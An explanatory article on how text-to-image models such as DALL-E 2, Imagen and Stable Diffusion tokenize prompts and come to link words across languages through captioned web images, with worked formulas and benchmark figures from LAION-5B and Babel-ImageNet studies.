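# How multilingual training data lets text-to-image models understand foreign words and word fragments

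## How does a text-to-image model turn words into a picture?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on images paired with captions, mostly taken from web pages. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, both from 2022, did much to make the technique widely known. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Millière combined pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for "birds" into "uccoisegeljaros", which is not a word in any language. When he gave DALL-E 2 this prompt, it generated pictures of birds.

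A text-to-image model first uses a tokenizer to cut the prompt into tokens, the units the model reads, which are often only pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Finally, an image generator builds the picture in steps, each guided by the embeddings.

### Cutting text into tokens

A tokenizer must express every prompt using a fixed list of tokens. If the list held only whole words, it would fail as soon as someone typed an unlisted name or compound. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) faced this problem in machine translation, where some German compounds are missing from every word list. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, they solved it by adapting byte pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994.

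The procedure begins with single letters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again, for as many rounds as the designer wants. Sennrich and colleagues include a short program that runs on a toy corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The end of a word counts as a symbol too. The first five rounds come out like this:

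| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end of word | 9 | est, at the end of a word |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The count of 9 in the first round comes from six occurrences of "newest" and three of "widest". The pair "s + t" is just as frequent, and the program takes whichever pair it counted first. The tokenizer handles "lowest", which is not in the corpus, by splitting it into letters and applying the merges in order, which produces two tokens, "low" and "est". It uses no rules about grammar or meaning, so it finds the superlative ending only because that ending is common, and many of its other splits differ from those a linguist would make.

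DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP's tokenizer puts all text in lower case, uses a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and has a limit of 76 tokens per text, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). Each token is essentially a unique ID number (*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, 2021), so the text encoder does not receive the spelling. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DALL-E 2, gives this as one likely reason why the model garbled the lettering on signs.

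Since merges follow frequency, the language that dominates the tokenizer's training text, usually English, gets most of the long tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) took translations of 997 English sentences and divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the original. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI language model whose architecture CLIP's text encoder borrows from, the average ratio was 3.19 for simplified Chinese, 4.39 for Hebrew and 7.51 for Hindi. Newer vocabularies are much more even. With the tokenizer of GPT-4o, from 2024, Hindi needs only 1.59 times as many tokens as English.

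Sentences in that collection average 21 words, which means at least 21 tokens in English. If CLIP's ratios are similar to GPT-2's, the Hindi version of an average sentence would need nearly 160 tokens, and more than half of it would not fit within the 76-token limit.

Text is still readable when it splits into many tokens. Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. A tokenizer that keeps all 256 as tokens, as GPT-2's does, can spell out text in any script, at worst one byte at a time. *Between words and characters* (2021) points out that the usual way of storing text uses one byte for a plain Latin letter but several for a character from most other scripts, so text in those scripts can need more tokens.

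An important exception is T5, a text model from Google that many image generators use. Its developers built its vocabulary of 32,000 pieces to cover English, German, French and Romanian, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Churchill and Skiena found that it contains just ten characters that take three bytes to store, a class that includes nearly all Chinese characters and the whole Hindi script. A Chinese prompt therefore reaches T5 as little more than a row of "unknown" marks.

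### From tokens to embeddings

A token's ID number doesn't indicate what the token means, so the text encoder has to supply the meaning. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers (twelve in the base version of CLIP). Each layer adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. CLIP then derives a single embedding for the whole prompt from the output at a marker that ends the text.

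One can picture an embedding as an arrow from the centre of a space with a great many dimensions. To compare two embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. With two numbers per list, (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1 because they point the same way and the score ignores length. The arrows (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0, while (1, 2) and (−1, −2) point in opposite directions and score −1. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The CLIP image embeddings in DALL-E 2 have 1,024, although Ramesh and colleagues could compress them to 319 with almost no loss.

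CLIP's training gives these directions their visual meaning. The two encoders receive a batch of images and captions and must match each caption to its image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which allowed more than a billion possible pairings, but only the original 32,768 were real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lower that of the false ones. After training on 400 million image-caption pairs, the vector for the text "a photo of a dog" points in roughly the same direction as the vectors for photos of dogs.

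Even decent matches between an image and its text score far below 1. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used trained CLIP models to filter a huge collection of web images with text. It kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. Even these low thresholds removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

### Why the captions are in many languages

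In collections of this kind, the caption is usually the image's alt-text, a short description in a web page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind users and search engines use to index the page. People tend to write alt-text in the language of their page, so a web crawl picks up captions in Russian, French or Chinese along with English ones. Millière notes that non-English captions often end up in training sets whose makers didn't set out to cover several languages.

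Non-English captions stay in the training data unless someone removes them, normally with a program that guesses the language of each caption. Schuhmann and colleagues used one to sort their image-caption pairs into English, other languages and no detectable language, but they released all three groups. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (2024) kept only the English pairs, about 3.4 billion from a collection of over 10 billion. Even a strict filter has trouble with very short captions, because the name of a product or a town may not belong to any one language.

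CLIP's training set falls somewhere in between. Radford and colleagues searched the internet for pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 queries. The core of that list was every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the set favours English heavily. But they describe no step that removes other languages, and an Italian caption could match a query through a place name or a brand.

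### From embeddings to a picture

The generators in DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in Imagen. During training, the developers add random noise to a captioned image and have the network estimate the clean image from the noisy one and the caption's embeddings. They train the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true image. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Imagen does this first at 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge the result to 1,024 by 1,024.

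The prompt enters at each of these steps through a mechanism called cross-attention, which lets every part of the developing picture draw on the embeddings of individual tokens. A second device, classifier-free guidance, strengthens the effect. The model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

guided estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

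With w = 1, the formula leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged. With larger values, the guided estimate differs from the promptless one by w times as much as the ordinary estimate does, so if w is 5, the prompt's effect at that step becomes five times stronger. Weak effects are multiplied too, which matters for words that were rare in the encoder's training data. Saharia and colleagues write that Imagen depends critically on guidance, though too much of it produces garish, unnatural images.

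DALL-E 2 takes a slightly longer route. Between the text encoder and the generator sits an extra network, the prior, which takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and produces a plausible CLIP image embedding. The generator, which Ramesh and colleagues call the decoder, turns that into pixels. In symbols,

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

where y is the caption, z the image embedding and x the finished image. The last factor is the prior and the one before it is the decoder. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, puts the training data at roughly 650 million image-caption pairs.

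Ramesh and colleagues also tried removing the prior and giving the decoder a text embedding in place of an image embedding. The pictures got worse, with their score rising from 7.99 to 16.55 on a standard measure of how far generated images depart from real ones. But the researchers still described the results as reasonable, even though the decoder had not been trained for that substitution. This is fairly direct evidence that CLIP places a text close enough to the matching images for one to stand in for the other.

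It also makes the invented bird word less strange. The system converts any string of letters into tokens, and those tokens into an embedding, without checking whether the word exists. It then draws whatever the embedding corresponds to, which for "uccoisegeljaros" was birds.

### CLIP, T5 and large language models as text encoders

Image generators use very different text encoders, and the choice affects how they handle foreign words. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL use CLIP encoders (*oboro*, 2025), which learn from captioned images before the generator is trained. Any foreign word that appeared often enough in those captions may already be linked to particular visual features.

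T5 learned from text alone, and its developers kept only web pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. Imagen uses the largest T5 encoder and leaves it frozen, meaning that training the generator does not alter it. Because T5 was not trained on images, the generator has to learn from its own captioned images how to turn T5's embeddings into pictures. Saharia and colleagues found that T5 and CLIP performed about equally on simple captions, but human raters preferred the images made with T5 on a set of 200 difficult prompts. Later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use both encoders.

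Some newer designs take their embeddings from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *LDGen* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including Sana, which uses the output of the language model's final layer, and Kolors, which replaces SDXL's CLIP encoder with the language model ChatGLM. In early 2025, CLIP and T5 were still the most common choices, though *LDGen* describes both as tailored mainly to English. In November 2025, *oboro* reported testing the options and staying with T5.

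Unlike most older encoders, a language model is trained on large amounts of text in many languages. It can learn from text alone that "Hund" and "dog" mean the same thing. If the two words get similar embeddings, a generator trained on captions that use "dog" but never "Hund" may still be able to draw a dog from a German prompt.

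## How do words from different languages come to call up the same picture?

The German word "Vogel" and the English word "bird" can end up with similar embeddings in CLIP because web pages use both in captions for photographs of birds. Nothing in CLIP's training data marks the two words as translations. The similarity comes from the rule by which training adjusts CLIP's two encoders.

### The contrastive loss

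Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, which researchers call a loss. After each batch, the training program changes the encoders slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a batch of N image-caption pairs, the loss that Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) set out in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* as the standard one for models like CLIP amounts to this:

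L = −1/(2N) × Σᵢ (log Pᵢ + log Qᵢ)

Pᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ)

Qᵢ = exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ)

- xᵢ is the embedding of image i, scaled to length 1.
- yᵢ is the embedding of caption i, also scaled to length 1, so xᵢ·yⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j.
- t is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The model learns it along with everything else.
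- exp(a) means e to the power of a, and log is the natural logarithm.
- Σᵢ and Σⱼ are sums over all N members of the batch.

Pᵢ compares the right caption for image i with every caption in the batch. If the right caption scores far above the others, Pᵢ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the image adds almost nothing to the loss. Qᵢ does the same for caption i, comparing the right image with every image in the batch.

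In an invented batch of three pairs, a photo of a bird has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and of 0.10 and 0.05 with the other two. Radford and colleagues started t at about 14.3 and let it rise to at most 100. P for this photo is 0.92 when t is 14.3 and practically 1 when t is 100. Even a similarity as low as 0.30 is enough when the wrong captions score lower.

The value of t matters much more in large batches. If all 32,767 wrong captions in one of CLIP's batches scored 0.2 below the right one, P would be about 0.0005 at the starting value of t and 0.9999 at the maximum.

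The formula is still the usual starting point. *TeMo* (2026) uses it but lets the equivalent of t vary from pair to pair. Zhai and colleagues proposed a simpler loss that treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, and trained one version on captions in 100 languages. This loss also draws matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so the reasoning below applies to it too.

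### How photographs connect "bird" and "Vogel"

Suppose an English web page captions a photo of a sparrow "small bird on a branch", and a German page captions a different photo "Vogel im Garten" (bird in the garden). Training can link "bird" and "Vogel" even though no caption contains both words and the two image-caption pairs need not appear in the same batch.

1. The English pair comes up. Training moves the caption and the sparrow photo closer together, and moves the caption away from the other images in the batch, which might show cars or kitchens. After many such pairs, captions with "bird" lie near photos of birds. The image encoder has also become better at detecting beaks and feathers, since these help to pick out the right caption.
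2. The German pair comes up. The image encoder receives only the pixels, with no information about the language of the page, so it places the new photo near the other birds.
3. Training moves "Vogel im Garten" towards that photo, and therefore towards the region where the captions with "bird" already lie. It also moves the caption away from cars and kitchens, just as it did with the English one.

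When both pairs do land in the same batch, the loss counts every caption except a photo's original one as wrong. Training therefore pushes "Vogel im Garten" away from the sparrow photo, even though the caption describes the photo fairly well. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption behind this "noisy and imperfect". Training also pushes English captions about birds away from each other's photos, so this effect would keep the languages apart only if German and English bird photos differed in some consistent way.

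The idea is older than CLIP. In *Image Pivoting for Learning Multilingual Multimodal Representations*, Gella, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) used images as a pivot to connect English and German. Each of their 29,000 training images had five English and five German descriptions, written independently by different people, so the German sentences weren't translations of the English ones. Their loss required the right description of an image to score higher than wrong ones by a fixed margin, and the basic version never compared an English sentence with a German one. The researchers reasoned that if each sentence moves closer to the image, sentences in different languages "may also come closer" to each other.

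Training on both languages helped modestly. Given a German description, the model ranked the right photo first in 22.5% of cases, compared with 21.0% for a similar model trained on German alone. For English, the figure rose from 25.8% to 26.2%. German probably gained more because over half of the words in its descriptions occurred only once, so the English data could help more. A second version was also trained to place the English and German descriptions of an image close together, and it did better on some measures and worse on others.

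Each language had its own text encoder, so similar spelling couldn't have produced the gains. But Gella and colleagues tested the languages separately and didn't measure how close a German sentence came to an English one. The survey *Multilingual Multimodality* (2022) describes several later methods built on the same idea. In one, a system generates captions in two languages for the same image and trains by translating between them.

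### Why closeness to an image is not enough

Two words that are both close to the same image must be close to each other, but only if "close" means very close. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "bird" and "Vogel" both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one image embedding. Each then lies about 26 degrees away from the image, so the words are at most 52 degrees apart. In general, if both have similarity c with the image, their similarity with each other is at least

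2c² − 1

For c = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62, which is a strong guarantee, but real pairs score far lower. At 0.28, the threshold that Schuhmann and colleagues used to select English pairs, the bound is −0.84, so the two words could both pass even if their vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

The exact relationship shows what is missing:

similarity of the two words = c² + (1 − c²) × r

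Here r is the cosine similarity between the two word embeddings after removing the part of each that points along the image embedding. When c is 0.9, the image contributes 0.81 to the result and r has little influence. When c is 0.28, the image contributes only 0.08, so the result depends almost entirely on r, and this one image provides no information about r.

One response is to rely only on strong links. Surís, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) did this in *Globetrotter*, which trained a model on images captioned in 52 languages, with each image captioned in only one. To estimate whether two captions mean the same, they multiplied three similarities: between the first caption and its image, between the two images, and between the second image and its caption. They took the cube root, set anything below 0.4 to 0, and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. Three similarities of 0.9 give a score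 of 0.83, but if the similarity between the images falls to 0.05, the score is 0 and the model doesn't treat the captions as a match.

CLIP has no step that compares captions with one another. Its alignment has to come from ranking each caption's image against thousands of mismatched ones. These invented similarities show the principle:

| Word | Sparrow photo | Gull photo | Car photo | Photo of bread |
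|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Vogel | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Auto (German for "car") | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Similarity with a single image barely constrains where the embedding of "Vogel" lies, but each additional image narrows it down. DALL-E 2 uses embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so if two words had exactly the same similarity with each of 1,024 images whose embeddings pointed in independent directions, the two words' embeddings would be identical.

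Training gives "bird" and "Vogel" similar but not identical embeddings, because it requires the right pairs to score highest, not the two words to score equally. The embeddings can also differ in ways that have no bearing on images, because such differences barely affect the ranking.

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025) tested whether this kind of training aligns languages. They used Google Translate to translate the English captions of 118,000 photographs into Spanish, Japanese and Hindi. Each photo appeared with a caption in only one of the four languages, so the encoder never received a sentence together with its translation. The researchers then took sentences in 203 languages and checked how often the nearest English sentence, by cosine similarity, was the correct translation.

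| Training | All 203 languages | 92 languages the encoder already knew | 111 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Photos with English captions | 18.3% | 27.5% | 10.7% |
| Photos with captions in four languages | 55.7% | 82.2% | 33.7% |
| English sentences with translations, no photos | 62.2% | 92.6% | 37.1% |

Photographs worked nearly as well as translations, which strongly supports the pivot idea. But the text encoder, XLM-R, had already been trained on text in about 100 languages. Part of the result may come from that earlier training, since even English captions alone raised the score from 0.5% to 18.3%. CLIP did not have this advantage, because Radford and colleagues trained both of its encoders from scratch.

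Quechua, a language of the Andes, is a cleaner case because XLM-R had not trained on it. When Krasner and colleagues added Quechua captions, the score for Quechua rose from 18.0% to 29.2%, so captions can help a model learn a new language, though here they did so only partially. The average over all languages fell from 55.7% to 50.4%, probably because the same number of photos now covered five languages. The captions were also machine translations of careful English descriptions, and alt-text on the web is much messier.

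### Shared spelling, mixed captions and translated sentences

Shared spelling links languages, as photographs do. Many words, such as "hotel", "taxi" and "pizza", are spelled the same in several languages. A tokenizer produces the same tokens for such a word whichever language it comes from, so the text encoder starts from the same numbers, and whatever it learned from English captions applies immediately. When Surís and colleagues trained a version of their model without images, it still learned some basic links between languages from shared tokens.

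For Dutch and English, *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compiled 2,806 words that share both form and meaning and 511 that share only their form. On that list, words with the same spelling also share a meaning about 85% of the time. The figure would be different for other language pairs, because Dutch and English are closely related. English and Hindi use different scripts, so they have no spellings in common apart from brand names and the like.

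The effect is large enough to distort measurements. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023) built *Babel-ImageNet*, a test that asks multilingual CLIP models to classify photographs using class names in 100 languages. They removed every name spelled the same as an English name for the class, because the models would have relied on the English word and appeared to know the other language better than they did.

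Captions that mix languages provide another link. An online shop might describe a product as "Vogel Aufkleber bird sticker" so that customers from several countries find it. CLIP turns the whole caption into one embedding and moves it towards one image, so "Vogel" and "bird" become associated with the same picture directly. In LAION-5B, such captions are most likely to be among the 1.27 billion pairs whose language could not be clearly detected. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, captions in this group can include product tags and keywords for search engines. But many may be only names, so it is hard to say how much mixed-language captions contribute.

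In CLIP's training set, many of the foreign-language captions may also contain English, because every caption had to include one of the mainly English search terms.

Distillation works differently, since someone deliberately teaches the encoder a new language. Reimers and Gurevych (2020) introduced the method for sentence embeddings in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*. It needs a finished English encoder, called the teacher, a multilingual encoder, called the student, and a collection of English sentences with translations. Training minimises the average of

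|teacher(s) − student(s)|² + |teacher(s) − student(t)|²

where s is an English sentence, t is its translation, and the bars stand for the length of the difference between two embeddings. If s is "a bird on a branch", the teacher turns it into an embedding. The student must produce the same embedding from the English sentence and also from "ein Vogel auf einem Ast". Whereas contrastive training only requires the right pairs to score highest, distillation specifies exactly where the German sentence should go.

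Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied this to CLIP in *AltCLIP*. They used CLIP's text encoder as the teacher and XLM-R as the student, and trained on 36 million pairs of parallel English and Chinese texts. The student needed no images because the teacher's embeddings already matched those of the right images. On a Chinese version of ImageNet, a standard photo classification test, accuracy rose from 1.9% with the original CLIP to 58.2% after this stage. A second stage used contrastive training on two million captioned images to improve the match between text and images.

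Models can also learn from captions and translations at the same time. Jain, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained *MURAL* on 1.8 billion image-caption pairs and billions of translation pairs. For languages with plenty of captions, it performed as well as or better than training on captions alone. For eight languages with few captions, it improved retrieval of matching images and texts from Wikipedia by 8.1% on average. This suggests that translations can partly make up for a shortage of captioned images.

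### Does everything pass through English?

With a distilled encoder, a text-to-image model does something close to translating "Vogel" into "bird" and then drawing a bird. The encoder has no separate translation step when someone enters a prompt, but it was trained to match the embedding of every German sentence to that of its English translation.

This can lose distinctions that another language makes but English usually doesn't. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light blue ("goluboy") and dark blue ("siniy"). If the translations render both as "blue", the student gets the same target for both, and more training won't teach it the difference.

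Other methods also deliberately use English as an intermediary. *uCLIP* (2025) uses an English query to retrieve matching images and matching sentences in other languages, then trains small additional networks to align the two sets. The finished system doesn't need English, but its training linked Czech sentences to photos only through English queries.

Contrastive training has no such centre. The loss matches images with captions without reference to the captions' language, so a model trained only on German and Russian captions could link the two words for "bird" without English. *Globetrotter* provides some evidence for this. It was trained without a designated central language, and Surís and colleagues tested it by looking for translations in all 52 languages at once, not only in English. However, their captions were machine-translated from English, so their subjects and style of description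 were the same in every language.

English still has a lot of influence because it is so common in the training data. LAION-5B has 2.32 billion English image-text pairs, roughly ten times as many as Russian, the next most common language. The image encoder therefore becomes best at detecting whatever English captions tend to mention, and the model places words from other languages in a space that mostly reflects those captions.

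Geigle and colleagues describe a large multilingual version of CLIP whose developers took the image encoder from an English model, froze it, and trained only the text encoder on captions in many languages. The text encoder learned to match foreign words directly to photographs rather than to English words, but the photographs' positions still came from training on English captions.

Languages that appear often in the training data also end up better aligned. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) used two multilingual CLIP models to find the part of an image that matches a word, and compared each language's results with those for English. The comparison covered 13 languages, 11 concepts and 210 images. Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish agreed less with English than better-resourced languages did. The gap was 0.114 for the smaller model and 0.143 for the larger,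 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same area).

Since the image encoder was the same for every language, the deficit must come from the text encoder, and a much larger image encoder did not remove it. But the experiment measured other languages against English, so it can't show whether the model organises everything around English or was just trained on less Basque.

Encoders based on language models can already link translations without any images. *ProCLIP* (2025) uses this to connect many languages to pictures through captions in only one language.

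### One spelling, two meanings

Shared spelling becomes a problem when the meanings differ. In German, "Gift" means poison. Linguists call such pairs false friends. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) gives an example from two closely related languages: "polisi" means police in Indonesian but policy in Malay. Some words share only some of their meanings across languages. In Dutch, "monster" can mean the same as in English, but it can also mean a sample.

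CLIP's tokenizer lowercases all text, so German "Gift" (poison) and English "gift" become identical, and the text encoder can tell them apart only by the surrounding words. "Birthday gift" and "Vorsicht, Gift" (caution, poison) can get very different embeddings, but the word on its own has one embedding for both meanings.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the compromise. Suppose that photos of presents and photos of poison have embeddings at right angles, and that training places "gift" where its average similarity to its photos is highest. If there are four photos of presents for every photo of poison, the best position has a similarity of 0.97 with presents and 0.24 with poison. If there are 50 for every one, the similarity with poison falls to 0.02. The rarer meaning fades quickly, and it is likely to be the German one, because English captions are much more common.

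Language models trained only on text also have trouble with false friends. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (January 2025) tested whether several of them could tell if an English and a French word mean the same. They did about 15 times better on false friends with slightly different spellings than on those with identical ones. BLOOMZ's score of 90% on false friends is misleading, because it answered "false" to almost everything and got only 21.9% right on words that do share a meaning. Current models may do better.

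The closest evidence for image generators comes from English words with two meanings. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 17 prompts containing such a word and generated 12 images for each. On average, 80.3% of the images showed both meanings, whereas a human reader would settle on one. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of the 12 images contained both the animal and the wooden bat.

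The researchers chose these prompts to provoke the effect. Most of the words produced only one meaning on their own, and the second appeared when the rest of the prompt suggested it. Only "bass" and "date" produced both meanings without such context. More specific wording, such as "fruit bat", usually prevented the problem.

In a much larger test, *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) ran 171 ambiguous words through 11 newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Human raters judged that about 95% of the images did not show two meanings at once. The words stood alone, without a context to bring out the second meaning, so this is consistent with the earlier result. When an image shows only one meaning, it may not be the one a dictionary lists first. For example, several generators often produced the cartoon character Stitch for the word "stitch".

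The prompt "Gift" alone would probably produce a present most of the time. A longer prompt that suits both the English meaning and the German one, "poison", might produce both, if the encoder was trained on enough German captions to learn the German meaning.

Kaskov and colleagues also point out that going through English can make an unambiguous word ambiguous. Their example is the Russian word "свидание", which means a social meeting. Some services translate prompts into English first, and the English word, "date", can also mean a fruit or a calendar day. In the 2022 test, seven of the 12 images that DALL-E 2 generated for "date" showed two meanings, typically as a couple holding the fruit. An encoder trained on Russian captions would have learned "свидание" from pictures of people meeting, without linking it to fruit. A distilled encoder is more likely to pick up the ambiguity, because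 it could be trained to match a short Russian text containing the word to the English embedding of "date", which includes the fruit meaning.

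## How much foreign-language text is in the training data, and does the amount matter?

A model can learn from captioned photographs that "Vogel" means "bird" only if some of the captions are in German, so one would expect it to do better in languages with more captions. Outsiders can't check this for most image generators because the training sets are private. But Schuhmann and colleagues published the web address and caption of each of the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B, so other researchers can count the captions in each language and compare the counts with how well models trained on the dataset perform in those languages.

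### What LAION-5B contains

The images come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored copies of web pages since 2008. Schuhmann and colleagues built the collection in four steps:

1. They searched the code of each page for images with alt-text.
2. They ran a language detector over the alt-texts.
3. They downloaded the images and discarded those under 5 kilobytes or with fewer than five characters of text.
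4. They used CLIP models to remove poor matches, with similarity thresholds of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others.

LAION-5B contains 2.32 billion English image-text pairs (about 40%), 2.26 billion pairs in over 100 other languages (39%) and 1.27 billion pairs with no clear language (22%). Russian has the largest share of the multilingual part at 10.6%, or roughly 240 million pairs, followed by French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%). The largest earlier multilingual collection, taken from Wikipedia, had about 36 million pairs, so LAION-5B has several times as many in Chinese alone.

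The last step used OpenAI's CLIP for English captions and a multilingual CLIP for the others. The multilingual model learned from English too, because its makers distilled it from OpenAI's model. According to Geigle and colleagues, the version described in its makers' paper was trained on three million English captions translated into 69 languages. In effect, it scored a Turkish caption by how well a rough English equivalent would fit the image.

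This probably gave captions about things that English captions rarely mention, such as a local dish, a lower chance of passing. The model's scores were probably also close to noise in languages it had barely learned. When Geigle and colleagues had the published version classify photos, it got 20% right with German class names but only about 1% with Amharic, Khmer and Lao ones, roughly what guessing would give. LAION-5B has around 150 million German pairs and only about 12,000 Lao ones, but the web also has far less Lao than German, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the filter.

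Filtering favours English captions. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, estimated that about a third of the captions in a nearly raw web crawl were English. When they ranked the image-caption pairs by how well the two matched, English dominated the top of the list. In LAION-5B, English accounts for 51% of the captions whose language is clear.

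Some models are trained on only part of LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, used several subsets, including the English one. But a text-to-image model can also learn foreign words through its text encoder, which usually has its own training set.

### Foreign text in "English" collections

Text collections described as English usually contain some other languages too. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector line by line over six collections used to train well-known English text models. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of foreign text. This was less than 1% of every collection, including 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, the text encoder in Imagen. Because these collections are so large, a fraction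 of a percent can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens.

Language detectors miss some foreign text and flag some English by mistake, so the researchers also read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most were entirely in another language. Some mixed English with another language, and a few contained translations, such as a Japanese word followed by its English meaning. In a collection of stories, however, 55 of the 200 lines were in English, often dialogue in non-standard spelling.

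Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested whether the amount of foreign text in the training data predicts how well a model handles a language. The models had to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in more than 50 languages. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between the amount of text in a language and accuracy in that language was 0.59 for the smaller version of RoBERTa, 0.67 for the larger version and a little over 0.3 for BERT, an older model.

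For T5 the figure was only 0.13, probably because T5 turns so much text in non-Latin scripts into "unknown" tokens. Among languages written in the Latin alphabet, it was 0.31. T5 even did better than a multilingual version of BERT on some languages, including German and Portuguese.

These are correlations, and a language with a lot of stray text may have other advantages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked one of them, grammatical similarity to English, and found that for RoBERTa it predicted accuracy less well than the amount of text did. Retraining the same model without the foreign text would be the decisive test, but they didn't do this and consider it nearly impossible at this scale, because the detectors needed to remove that text are the same ones that missed it.

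All of these models learned from text alone. "English" caption collections may well contain a larger share of foreign text, because short captions are harder for a language detector to classify. If the detector mislabelled 1% of LAION-5B's English part, 23 million captions would be affected.

### Testing CLIP in 100 languages

Babel-ImageNet, a test by Geigle and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence for models trained on captioned images. The researchers looked up the names of the 1,000 photo classes in the standard ImageNet test in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and left out machine translations. Each name is placed in 80 translated phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the model averages the resulting embeddings. To classify a photo, the model compares it with every class name in the language and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity.

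BabelNet doesn't have a name for every class in every language, so the test has 973 classes in Finnish but only 18 in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Geigle and colleagues used these counts as a rough guide to how much material exists in each language and divided the languages into four groups. The test is easier in the rarer languages because it has fewer wrong answers to choose from.

| Model | Training | English | High-resource (16 languages) | Mid (35) | Low (32) | Very low (17) |
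|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP B-32 | 400 million pairs, mainly English | 63.4% | 9.2% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| OpenCLIP B-32 | LAION-5B | 62.3% | 39.5% | 30.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| OpenCLIP H-14 | LAION-5B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| M-CLIP L-14 | Distilled, 7 million captions translated into 48 languages | 52.3% | 40.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% | 19.8% |
| NLLB-SigLIP large | 100,000 captioned images, captions translated into 200 languages | 52.0% | 39.8% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 40.6% |

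The codes after the names indicate the size of the image encoder, from B (base) through L (large) to H (huge). OpenCLIP H-14 did far better than OpenAI's model in high-resource languages, but it has about eight times as many parameters. OpenCLIP B-32 is a fairer comparison. It scores almost the same as OpenAI's model in English but four times as high in high-resource languages. The foreign captions in LAION-5B are an obvious explanation, though not the only one. OpenCLIP's text encoder started from XLM-R, which had already been trained on text in many languages, and LAION-5B is also more than ten times as large as OpenAI's training set.

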